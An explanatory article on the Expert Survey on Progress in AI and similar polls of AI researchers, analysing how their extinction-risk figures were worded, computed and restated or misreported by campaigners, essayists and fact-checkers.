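# Media reporting and misreporting of surveys of AI researchers

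## What do surveys of AI researchers ask, and what have they found?

Since 2016, several groups have asked people who publish research in artificial intelligence (AI) when machines will match human abilities and how good or bad that would be for humanity. One of these polls, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists, campaigners and officials often quote it, most often for the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Not all restatements of its results match what the researchers answered, and checking them requires knowing who responded, how the questions were worded, and how a few thousand individual guesses were combined into one percentage.

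Katja Grace has led all four surveys. TIME's *Katja Grace* describes her as co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California. Her team posted the 2022 results online as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, covering both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

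### Who takes the survey

Grace's team collects the names of everyone who published in a given year at certain leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The venues are mostly conferences, since that is where most machine learning research appears. The team then emails everyone whose address it can find.

In the summer of 2022 the team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They were a random half of the authors; the other half received a different survey. AI Impacts counted 738 replies, some of them partial. In October 2023 the team widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It found addresses for 20,066 of roughly 21,800 authors. Messages to 1,607 of them bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question.

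The response rate, the percentage of invited people who took the survey, was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are not unusual for a poll of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Surveys sent to more people had lower rates, and the analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to over 20,000. A low rate can make results inaccurate through non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer hold different views from people who do not. The team tried to limit this bias in 2023 by paying respondents $50 and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk.

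In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022.

### The long-run impact question

Most of the survey is about topics other than extinction. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and when it will surpass people altogether. They also rate how much concern various harms deserve, from deepfakes to inequality. Two kinds of question are about the worst outcomes.

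The older question, about long-run impact, dates from 2016 and goes to every participant. Respondents must first assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and respondents are to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, which are extremely good (such as a surge in human flourishing), mildly good, neutral, mildly bad and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". News reports tend to pick up the number given for the last outcome.

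That number is conditional on such machines existing, so a researcher who thinks they never will still has to answer as if they will. It also covers more than extinction, which appears only as an example. Someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship could reasonably include that in the same category.

### The extinction-or-disempowerment questions

In 2022 the team added a second kind of question to clarify what people meant by their answers in that last box. It has three versions, and each respondent sees at most one.

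In the general version, respondents estimate how likely it is that future progress in AI will result in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version has the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version, new in 2023, adds the time limit "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

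The questions differ in cause, deadline and starting assumption. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count under the general version but arguably not under the loss-of-control version, because the AI did what its users wanted. Only the hundred-year version has a deadline. None of the three is conditional on high-level machine intelligence being developed, so a researcher who doubts that it will ever arrive can give a lower number for that reason.

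All four questions, including the long-run one, combine extinction with another outcome. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction and how much to humanity surviving without power over its future. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and she suspects that the literal part may be small. "Extinction or something as bad" is therefore a fair short description of these results. "Extinction" alone overstates them, because the researchers were never asked about it separately.

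### Why few people see any one question

The team shows each question to a random subset of respondents, so nobody receives the whole survey. This keeps the survey short (about 16 minutes for the median respondent) and lets the team measure how much wording affects the answers.

In 2023 about half of the respondents received the general version, about a quarter the loss-of-control version and about a quarter the hundred-year version. These versions received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers respectively, for a total of 2,637, or 95% of everyone who took part. The hundred-year version has only 655 answers because the other three quarters of respondents were given a different version, not because they declined to answer. The long-run impact question received 2,704 answers, or 97% of participants. Across the survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

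The 2022 results appear to rest on fewer responses. Only some of that year's respondents received a question about extinction or disempowerment, with 149 receiving the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. Of the 738 participants, 559 answered the question about long-run impact. Most of the gap is probably because more people left the survey partway through that year.

Because chance alone decides who sees which questions, even a small group is a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, though its results are less precise. By the usual formula, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points among 149 people and about 3 points among 1,321. That margin covers only the chance involved in assigning questions, so it doesn't account for any difference in opinion between people who took the survey and those who ignored the invitation.

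### Median, mean and share at or above 10%

Writers summarize these answers with three different numbers, which can be far apart. Suppose ten researchers answer the general version with 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 80%.

- The median is the middle answer. With ten answers there are two in the middle, both 5%, so the median is 5%.
- The mean is the arithmetic average. The answers add up to 140, and a tenth of that is 14%.
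- The share at or above 10% is the percentage of people who gave 10% or more. Four of the ten did, so the share is 40%.

A journalist could accurately report that the median answer in this group is a 5% chance, that the average is 14%, or that four in ten researchers see a chance of at least 10%. It would be false to write that the researchers put the risk at 40%, because that figure is a share of people, and nobody in the group gave an answer near 40%.

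The three numbers also respond to different changes. If the person who answered 80% had answered 20%, the mean would fall from 14% to 8%, while the median and the share would stay the same. If instead the two people who answered 5% had answered 10%, the median would double to 10% and the share would rise from 40% to 60%, but the mean would rise only to 15%. The mean depends heavily on a few extreme answers, while the share depends heavily on how many people answer just above or just below the chosen cutoff.

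There is one fixed link between them. Whenever the median is 10% or higher, at least half of the people gave 10% or more.

### What the researchers answered

The figures below come from Grace and colleagues and, for the 2022 long-run question, from AI Impacts as well.

| Survey | Question | Number who answered | Median | Mean | Share at or above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Long-run impact | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
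| 2022 | General version | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not reported |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control version | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | not reported |
| 2022 | Hundred-year version | not asked | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | Hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

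The medians limit what the two missing shares could be. In 2022, the median answer to the general version was 5% among 149 people, so fewer than half of them answered 10% or more. The median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10% among 162 people, so at least half of them answered 10% or more.

One passage in the paper by Grace and colleagues could mislead readers about the last column. It describes the 2023 respondents as estimating a "greater than 10%" chance. The correct threshold is 10% or more, as in the abstract and chart, so the count includes people who answered exactly 10%.

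In every row, as in the invented example, a minority of high answers pulls the mean well above the median. Opinions vary widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 0%. In 2023, on the same question, 58% put it at 5% or more, 38% at 10% or more, and about one in ten at 25% or more. A writer can therefore report a larger or smaller share of respondents by choosing a different threshold.

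Researchers can worry about extremely bad outcomes and still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

In both years, the question about loss of control drew higher answers than the general question about AI catastrophe. These results are hard to reconcile, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could end in catastrophe. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be noise, since different people had answered the two versions, or the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging a specific and vivid story to be more likely than the general case that contains it. Noise was a fair guess with about 150 people per question, but it is a weaker one now, because the same ordering appeared in 2023 with samples four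 to nine times as large. The gap of about three points between the two means would seldom arise by chance in samples of that size.

The answers to the long-run question and the general version are also hard to reconcile. Respondents should presumably count human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI as "extremely bad", and the long-run question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence exists ought to raise the number. Yet in 2023 the mean was 9% on the long-run question and 16.2% on the general version. Grace and colleagues call the answers to their extinction questions mostly consistent and close to those on long-run impact. That is true of the medians, but much less so of the means. One possible reason for the gap is that the long-run question makes respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which leaves less room for a high number than a question with a single blank.

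Researchers seem to have grown less worried between the two surveys on the long-run question, where the share of respondents answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, the same as in 2016. The four added venues are unlikely to explain the fall, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. On the general version, the mean barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Journalists could therefore cite real figures to report either that concern fell or that it held steady.

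Grace and colleagues review several other polls of AI researchers, whose different wordings make comparison harder still. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML a similar long-run question and got a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. A 2022 poll of 327 researchers in computational linguistics didn't ask for probabilities, but 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That 36% cannot go in the table above, because someone can agree that a catastrophe is plausible without giving it a 10% chance or any other specific probability.

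### The 2024 survey

Grace's team ran the survey a fourth time in 2024, and the results are long overdue. In July 2025, she wrote in a forum thread titled *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results "should be out soon". *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), her explanation of the methods, still listed them as "coming soon" when she posted it on October 31.

There is no sign that they have appeared since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, cites nothing in the series later than the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study from November, put the survey's question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general version in 2023. A news story from 2025 or 2026 that quotes this series therefore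 very likely reports opinions that researchers gave no later than October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

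## Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

The best-known claim about these surveys is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Its numbers are roughly right. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. The claim is less accurate about who answered and what they were asked.

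### Where the figure comes from

In August 2022, Katja Grace announced the first results of that year's survey in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). She reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. She also reported median answers to the two new questions about extinction or disempowerment, which were 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general version.

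These results support "half" on only one of the questions, the loss-of-control version, where at least 81 of 162 respondents gave 10% or more. Nearly half did on the long-run question (about 268 of 559), and fewer than half of the 149 respondents did on the general version.

Grace was also the first to shorten the claim. In the body of her post, she described the new questions as being about "human extinction explicitly" and gave the wording about disempowerment only in the footnotes. On the fuller results page, AI Impacts put the two questions under the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI", with the complete wording just below.

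### The AI Dilemma

The claim reached a much wider audience through Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media and AI. In a 2026 interview transcribed by Singju Post, Harris recalled that they interviewed a hundred leading people in AI in January 2023 and turned the results into a presentation, "The AI Dilemma". They presented it to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and released it as a podcast on March 24.

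Early in the talk, according to the transcript on Singju Post, Harris told the audience that 50% of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He repeated the figure, then asked whether anyone would board a plane if half of the engineers who made it thought there was a 10% chance it would crash. The podcast page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim first among its "major takeaways".

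Harris was using the loss-of-control version of the question, the only one on which half of the 2022 respondents gave 10% or more. He included loss of control as the cause, but he left out that the question also covered disempowerment, and he did not mention that the 50% came from 162 people. The speakers opened with this number, but a few minutes later Raskin told the audience that the scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than people and kills them was "not what we're here to talk about", although he considered it a real concern.

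The entertainment site BroBible covered the talk under the headline "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct", which omits the 10%. Taken literally, the headline understates the result, because three quarters of the 2022 respondents gave the worst long-run outcome more than a 0% chance. But many readers will take it to mean that half of researchers expect extinction. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, only 9% gave the worst outcome a chance of 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016.

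### The New York Times essay

On the day of the podcast, Harris and Raskin also published a guest essay in *The New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* opened with the airplane and then described the survey's respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". According to the essay, half of them saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" from future AI systems.

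The essay restores the disempowerment clause that the talk left out, but it describes the respondents less accurately. Only 311 of the survey's 738 participants answered either extinction-or-disempowerment question. Grace's team invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, wherever they worked, and did not seek out people at leading companies. The mistake makes the result sound like an admission by people in the industry.

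Harari and his co-authors also changed the stated cause. On stage Harris had spoken of human inability to control AI, but the essay mentions only "future A.I. systems", which is close to the wording of the general version. The change is logically defensible because losing control of AI is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, but fewer than half of the people who answered the general version gave 10% or more.

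Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counted three mentions of the survey in "The AI Dilemma" and called the claim false. That verdict is fair for the "over 700" wording but too harsh for what Harris told his audience about loss of control. His main mistake there was leaving out the disempowerment clause.

Some journalists described the same survey more carefully. Lester Holt of NBC News interviewed Harris and Raskin around that time (transcribed in the forum post *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*). He told viewers that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which matches both the 48% figure and the long-run question it came from. In a *New York Times* column, reprinted in Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*, Ezra Klein accurately quoted the whole loss-of-control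 question and gave its median answer of 10%, though he had picked the question with the higher median.

### The Time essay

A month later, on April 25, the physicist Max Tegmark published an essay in TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". Later in the essay he wrote "half of all AI researchers".

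Tegmark left out more than Harris had. He mentioned neither disempowerment nor loss of control, and he attributed the answers of a few hundred respondents to the entire profession. Both sentences link to the AI Impacts results page, which has no question about extinction alone.

The claim lost more details as others repeated it. Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence. *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, recommended the essay for newcomers and summed up its lesson as "An asteroid with a 10% risk of killing humanity is bad". This summary also dropped the "half" and presented some researchers' opinion as the actual size of the risk.

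### The claim after the 2023 survey

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) has a page titled *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It opens with a 2022 survey of 738 "attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML, 48% of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Of the four restatements, this is the closest to the wording of the survey question, and its percentage is correct. However, the respondents were authors, who may not have attended, and 559 of them answered the question. The page also omits the question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

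The bigger problem is the figure's age. In 2023 Grace's team asked nearly five times as many people the same question, and 38% answered 10% or more. That result had been public for more than a year and a half when the book came out. With the newer figure, the website would have reported "more than a third" instead of "48 percent".

Below the survey result, the page quotes eleven prominent people, several of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more. All eleven signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, so they don't represent the quarter of 2022 respondents who answered 0%. In a footnote, the website's writers warn against relying on such personal estimates, which they think may not be close to reality. They would also be alarmed by a 5% chance, so their case doesn't depend on the difference between 48% and 38%.

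The claim was still online in August 2026, when TIME modified the page with Tegmark's essay but kept both of his sentences about the survey. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a public argument about extinction, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These figures are individuals' opinions, but a reader could easily mistake one of them, a single researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade, for the survey result.

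The phrase "more than half of AI researchers" has since appeared in the news with another meaning. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a policy preference, which can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

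The table pairs each of the four main restatements with the survey question it most resembles. The percentages are the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more.

| Restatement | Closest question | 2022 result | 2023 result | Main departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, Center for Humane Technology | Loss-of-control version | At least 50% of 162 | 51% of 661 | No disempowerment |
| *New York Times* essay, Harari and colleagues | General version | Under 50% of 149 | 47% of 1,321 | "Over 700" people "behind" leading companies |
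| TIME essay, Tegmark | General version | Under 50% of 149 | 47% of 1,321 | No disempowerment; "all AI researchers" |
| Book website, If Anyone Builds It | Long-run impact | 48% of 559 | 38% of 2,704 | "Attendees"; older figure |

### "Half of AI researchers"

The 2023 survey supported Harris's claim better than the others'. On the loss-of-control version of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, so his "half" was still accurate with four times as many respondents. On the general version, 47% did, and given the margin of error, the true share was probably also slightly below half.

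Across the three extinction-or-disempowerment versions of the question, roughly 1,227 of 2,637 respondents, or just under 47%, gave at least a 10% chance. "Nearly half" is a fair summary of that total, but it overstates the 38% share on the long-run question. A writer who reports "half" without naming a question is using the top of the range.

"AI researchers" is a reasonable short name for people who publish at these conferences. But the percentages describe only those who replied, about one in six of those invited, and Tegmark's "all" has no support. The *Times* essay's mistake in saying that the respondents came from leading companies matters less. When Grace's team compared groups in 2023, respondents in industry and in academia both gave median risks of at least 5%, according to AI Impacts.

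### "A 10% chance"

The 10% cutoff doesn't show how widely answers varied on either side. On the long-run question in 2022, 52% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than a 10% chance, including the quarter who answered 0%. The other 48% included the 9% who gave it at least a 50% chance.

Writers sometimes confuse the share of researchers who expect extinction with the probability that researchers give it. In September 2025, Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* carried a correction for this mistake. The article had reported that 5% of AI researchers believe AI will lead to extinction, when 5% was the median chance that the researchers gave.

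### "Extinction"

Extinction means every human dies, while disempowerment means people survive but lose control of their future. For example, machines might run the economy, the armed forces and the government, with no way for anyone to take power back.

The survey's questions cover only disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, but they give no examples, so respondents had to decide what qualified. One respondent might include only a violent takeover, while another might include a world where automation leaves most people economically powerless, a scenario that the 2023 survey also listed separately among eleven possible worries.

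Grace explains in her FAQ for AI Impacts that she chose the broader wording to include outcomes that effectively end humanity, even if some people survive. She concedes that this wording has a drawback, because shortening the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind. It might mislead more than one would expect, because extinction and disempowerment may suggest different causes. A reader who sees "extinction" may picture a virus or a war, while a respondent may have been thinking of people slowly handing over every important decision.

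The survey data can't show how large this effect is. When Grace first saw the 2022 results, she took the high answers to the new questions as a sign that respondents had not merely been exaggerating ordinary disasters when they used the "extremely bad" category. This inference about severity is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish death from loss of power.

In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone, in a study that Grace and colleagues review. The AI experts' median estimate was a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 10%, which is lower than the medians in Grace's surveys. But the group was small and the question had a deadline, so the missing disempowerment clause may explain only part of the difference.

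There is also some evidence that extinction isn't what AI researchers worry about most. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about their greatest worry. The team found "a very different story" from the idea that researchers are fixated on extinction. This is compatible with Grace's results, since a person can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, but it counts against picturing half the profession as preoccupied with extinction.

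### The missing time limit

None of the four restatements includes a deadline, and neither did the 2022 questions. The restatements are accurate in this respect, but they let readers imagine that the danger is close. The 2022 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, 37 years after the survey.

In 2023, 41% of the people who received the hundred-year version of the question gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% on the general version, which set no deadline. The difference is small, though larger than chance would usually produce. Most of the researchers who see a risk of 10% or more seem to have the next hundred years in mind.

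With these corrections, the claim is that in 2023, nearly half of the AI conference authors who answered such a question gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is less frightening than Tegmark's version, but still striking.

### The airplane

The airplane comparison made the claim memorable, but it reports only the worried half of the engineers, and a listener may suppose that the other half consider the plane safe. Even if half of the engineers said 10% and the rest said 0%, their average estimate would be 5%, which is far too high a risk for a passenger to accept. The survey averages were higher. In 2022 the mean was 15.7% on the general version of the question and 20.5% on the loss-of-control version.

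The comparison fails because people who built a plane have its drawings, its test results and the crash records of similar aircraft. Grace's respondents had no such evidence about the machines in the questions, which nobody had built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the scenarios were unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do and when, and specified no mechanism for extinction.

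Grace and her co-authors caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The respondents were guessing about the risks of technology that does not exist yet, unlike engineers inspecting a plane they have built.

Critics can also object that no such airplane exists yet. This is a good reply to Harari and his co-authors, who moved straight from the 10% figure to "today's large language models" and called for limits on systems as powerful as GPT-4. Grace's team had asked about future AI, and had finished collecting answers seven months before GPT-4 came out. The distinction between current and future AI still mattered in 2026, when Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited the judgment in that year's International AI Safety Report that current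 systems cannot cause a loss of control.

The objection that the plane is unfinished is a weak reason to ignore the researchers. An engineer can warn against a kind of plane before anyone builds it, when the warning is easiest to act on. The *Times* essay warned that companies in a race would put everyone on board before anyone had checked the plane, and that concern applies even while the plane is unfinished. The plane is also closer to finished than it was in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios in 2026 that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities".

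The comparison with a flight also leaves out the potential benefits of AI. On average, the 2022 respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, against 14% for an extremely bad outcome and 17% for one that was bad on balance. Some people would accept a dangerous flight to reach a cure for a fatal illness. But a passenger can choose not to fly, whereas nobody could opt out of a catastrophe that affected all of humanity.

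### The asteroid

Tegmark's asteroid is in some ways a worse comparison. Astronomers would be tracking a real object, and their estimates would converge as they shared measurements of its orbit. If a quarter of them said 0% and 9% said 50% or more, the public would conclude that they hadn't yet worked out where it was going. An asteroid would also approach whatever people did, so the airplane is a better comparison for AI, which arrives only if people build it.

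Tegmark was mainly interested in how people respond to a warning, and the asteroid analogy is more useful for that. A 10% chance of disaster would justify a great deal of effort even if the astronomers were unsure of their figures. The forum writer who recommended his essay also thought the analogy would make it harder for critics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to respond with a comparison to airplane safety.

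But the astronomers in Tegmark's story sound an alarm, and by his own account most AI researchers do not. In the same essay he complained that most of them "hardly mention" superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, and that denial is common even among experts. If half of them saw a 10% chance of extinction, it would be strange for most of them to say so little about it.

A contributor to *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the survey answers mean much, arguing that researchers will give a number when asked without holding it as a considered belief. That is plausible for many respondents, and it is a reason to prefer "gave a 10% chance" to Harris's "believe". It probably isn't true of them all. Respondents who had already thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or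 somewhat higher than those from respondents who had thought about them less.

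## Did only 4% of researchers answer the question?

The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The most common rebuttal to the claim about half of AI researchers is that hardly any of them answered the question, and one widely shared calculation puts the figure at only 4%. That calculation wrongly counts people who never received the question as people who ignored it. The harder problem is that, with response rates this low, the researchers who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't.

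### The fact-checks

On May 9, two weeks after Tegmark's essay in TIME, Mathias Sundin of the news site Warp News published *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). He treated the claim as a factoid, an invented statement presented as fact. Grace's team had invited about 4,271 researchers in 2022, and 162 people had answered the loss-of-control version of the question. Sundin divided 162 by 4,271, got 3.8%, and reported a response rate of 4%. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day.

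Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also checked the claim in an essay whose title begins *Do half of AI researchers believe*. In a line that Techdirt quotes, she pointed out that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher".

Mitchell's figure is a count of people, so it doesn't share the flaw in Sundin's percentage. It may be slightly low, but her point holds either way. Eighty-one is half of 162 and the smallest count that fits the published median of 10%. It is exact only if the two middle answers were on either side of 10% and averaged 10%, as 5% and 15% do. More likely both were 10%, a round number that many people choose, and a few more than 81 people answered 10% or higher.

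### Why 4% is the wrong number

Sundin counted only the respondents who received one version of the question, but he compared them with everyone the team had invited. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 people to take a survey and 200 accept. The software randomly shows each of them either question A or question B, so about 100 people answer question A. Dividing 100 by 1,000 gives 10%, but only about 500 people would have seen question A if everyone had accepted. The response rate for question A is therefore 100 out of 500, or 20%, the same as for the whole survey.

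His method gives strange results for the 2023 survey. The team reached 18,459 people, and 655 of them answered the hundred-year version, so its response rate would be 3.5%. The rate would be 7% for the general version and 15% for the long-run question, although all three were part of one survey with one set of invitations. Each of the 39 questions about particular tasks, such as folding laundry, received around 250 answers, so the rate would be 1.4%. If the team had written twice as many versions of each question, all of these rates would have halved without any researcher behaving differently.

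Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw each question in the 2022 survey answered it. If that was true of the loss-of-control version, which 162 people answered, fewer than 180 people saw it.

A careful reader could have found this out at the time. Grace mentioned in her August 2022 announcement that the survey randomized its questions between participants. AI Impacts explained on its results page that each person received a random subset of the questions, and that only a subset of participants were asked the extinction questions. But it also described the 738 responses there as "some partial", and a reader who overlooked the remark about the extinction questions could take that to mean that most people had skipped them. Grace concedes in her FAQ for AI Impacts that the 2022 write-up was terse.

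At least one large survey of AI researchers did have a 4% response rate. According to Grace's FAQ, it was the 2025 survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, whose findings count against the idea that the field is preoccupied with human extinction. Anyone who would reject Grace's results over a 4% response rate has more reason to reject that survey.

### The missing answers in 2022

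Of the 738 people who took part in 2022, only 311 answered one of the two extinction-or-disempowerment questions. Some of the others had already left, since only 536 people finished the survey. The rest never received either question, because the team gave these questions to only some of the participants in 2022. In 2023, it gave a version to everyone who got that far. If all 311 were among the people who finished in 2022, about 225 others finished without seeing either question.

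The assignment was random except for people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or in Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey. They received the same questions as before so that the team could compare their answers over time. They had originally received those questions at random too, so the exception probably made little difference to the results.

The long-run question went to everyone, but only 559 people answered it, 179 fewer than took part in the survey. The 202 people who left early could account for the whole gap. In 2023 the software apparently didn't allow people to skip that question. If the same was true in 2022, 179 people left before answering it and only 23 left afterward, so 96% of those who answered a question with human extinction as its example went on to finish the survey.

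Grace's published reply to the charge that dropouts distorted the results uses the 2023 survey, which 95% of participants finished. She shows that the 2023 medians would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped a question had been less worried than everyone who answered. The 2022 results are less secure. About 268 people that year gave the worst long-run outcome at least a 10% chance, which is 48% of the 559 who answered but only 36% of all 738 participants.

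The true share of participants who would have answered 10% or more was between 36%, if none of the 179 missing people would have done so, and 61%, if all of them would have. The same calculation for 2023 gives a much narrower range, from 37% to 40%.

Neither extreme is likely for 2022. The survey asks for many dates and probabilities before the long-run question, so boredom seems a more likely reason for quitting than an opinion about extinction. But the 2023 figures can't prove that, and a writer who wants the more dependable result has another reason to prefer 38% to 48%.

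### Is 162 people too few?

Mitchell's objection is about sampling error, the inaccuracy that arises when chance decides which members of a group answer a question. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who gave a certain answer and n is the number of people who answered. For 81 people out of 162, p is 0.5 and the margin is 0.077, or about 8 percentage points. If all of the 2022 participants had answered the loss-of-control version, somewhere between 42% and 58% of them would probably have given 10% or more. That range is too wide to tell a small majority from a minority. It is narrow enough to rule out the possibility that only a quarter of participants saw a risk that high.

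Techdirt contrasted the 81 people with the hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in the world and called generalizing from one to the other "quite a stretch". But the size of the profession has very little effect on the margin of error, and the usual formula leaves it out. National opinion polls routinely question about a thousand people in a country of many millions. How well the 81 represent AI researchers depends on whether they resemble the people who didn't answer, and whether authors at two conferences resemble AI researchers in general.

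The 2023 survey largely resolved the complaint about small numbers. The loss-of-control version of the question received 661 answers, which reduced the margin of error to about 4 points, and about half of respondents still gave a probability of at least 10%.

### How non-response bias could change the result

More answers reduce sampling error but not non-response bias. If worried researchers are more willing to take a survey, inviting five times as many people will produce five times as many answers, but worried researchers will be just as overrepresented.

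A survey with a 5% response rate can be accurate if the people who answer resemble those who don't. But the lower the rate, the further off the result could be if nonrespondents hold different views, and medical journals such as *JAMA* generally want a rate of about 60%. In 2023, 47% of respondents given the general version of the question put the risk at 10% or more. If the people given that version were typical of all respondents, who made up 15% of those invited, then about 7% of the invited researchers saw a risk that high and about 8% did not. The views of the other 85% have to be inferred.

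To see how the inference can fail, suppose a survey invites 3,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 think the risk is at least 10% and 2,000 think it is lower. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second respond, the survey gets 200 answers from each. It will report that half of researchers see a risk of at least 10%, when the true share is one third. The overall response rate would be 13%, close to the real survey's.

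The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the share of respondents at or above some threshold, and let r be how many times as likely those people are to respond as everyone else. Each of them then stands for fewer researchers than other respondents do, by a factor of r, so the correction divides their share by r before comparing it with the rest:

true share = (p/r) / (p/r + 1 − p) = p / (p + r(1 − p)).

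With p = 0.5 and r = 2, this is 0.5/1.5, or one third, as in the example.

A smaller imbalance could overturn one of the survey's main findings. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and Grace and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that a majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. With p = 0.58 and r = 1.38, the formula gives 0.58/(0.58 + 0.58), or half, which is no longer a majority. An r of 1.38 requires only a modest difference in response rates, such as 17.4% among the more worried half and 12.6% among the less worried half.

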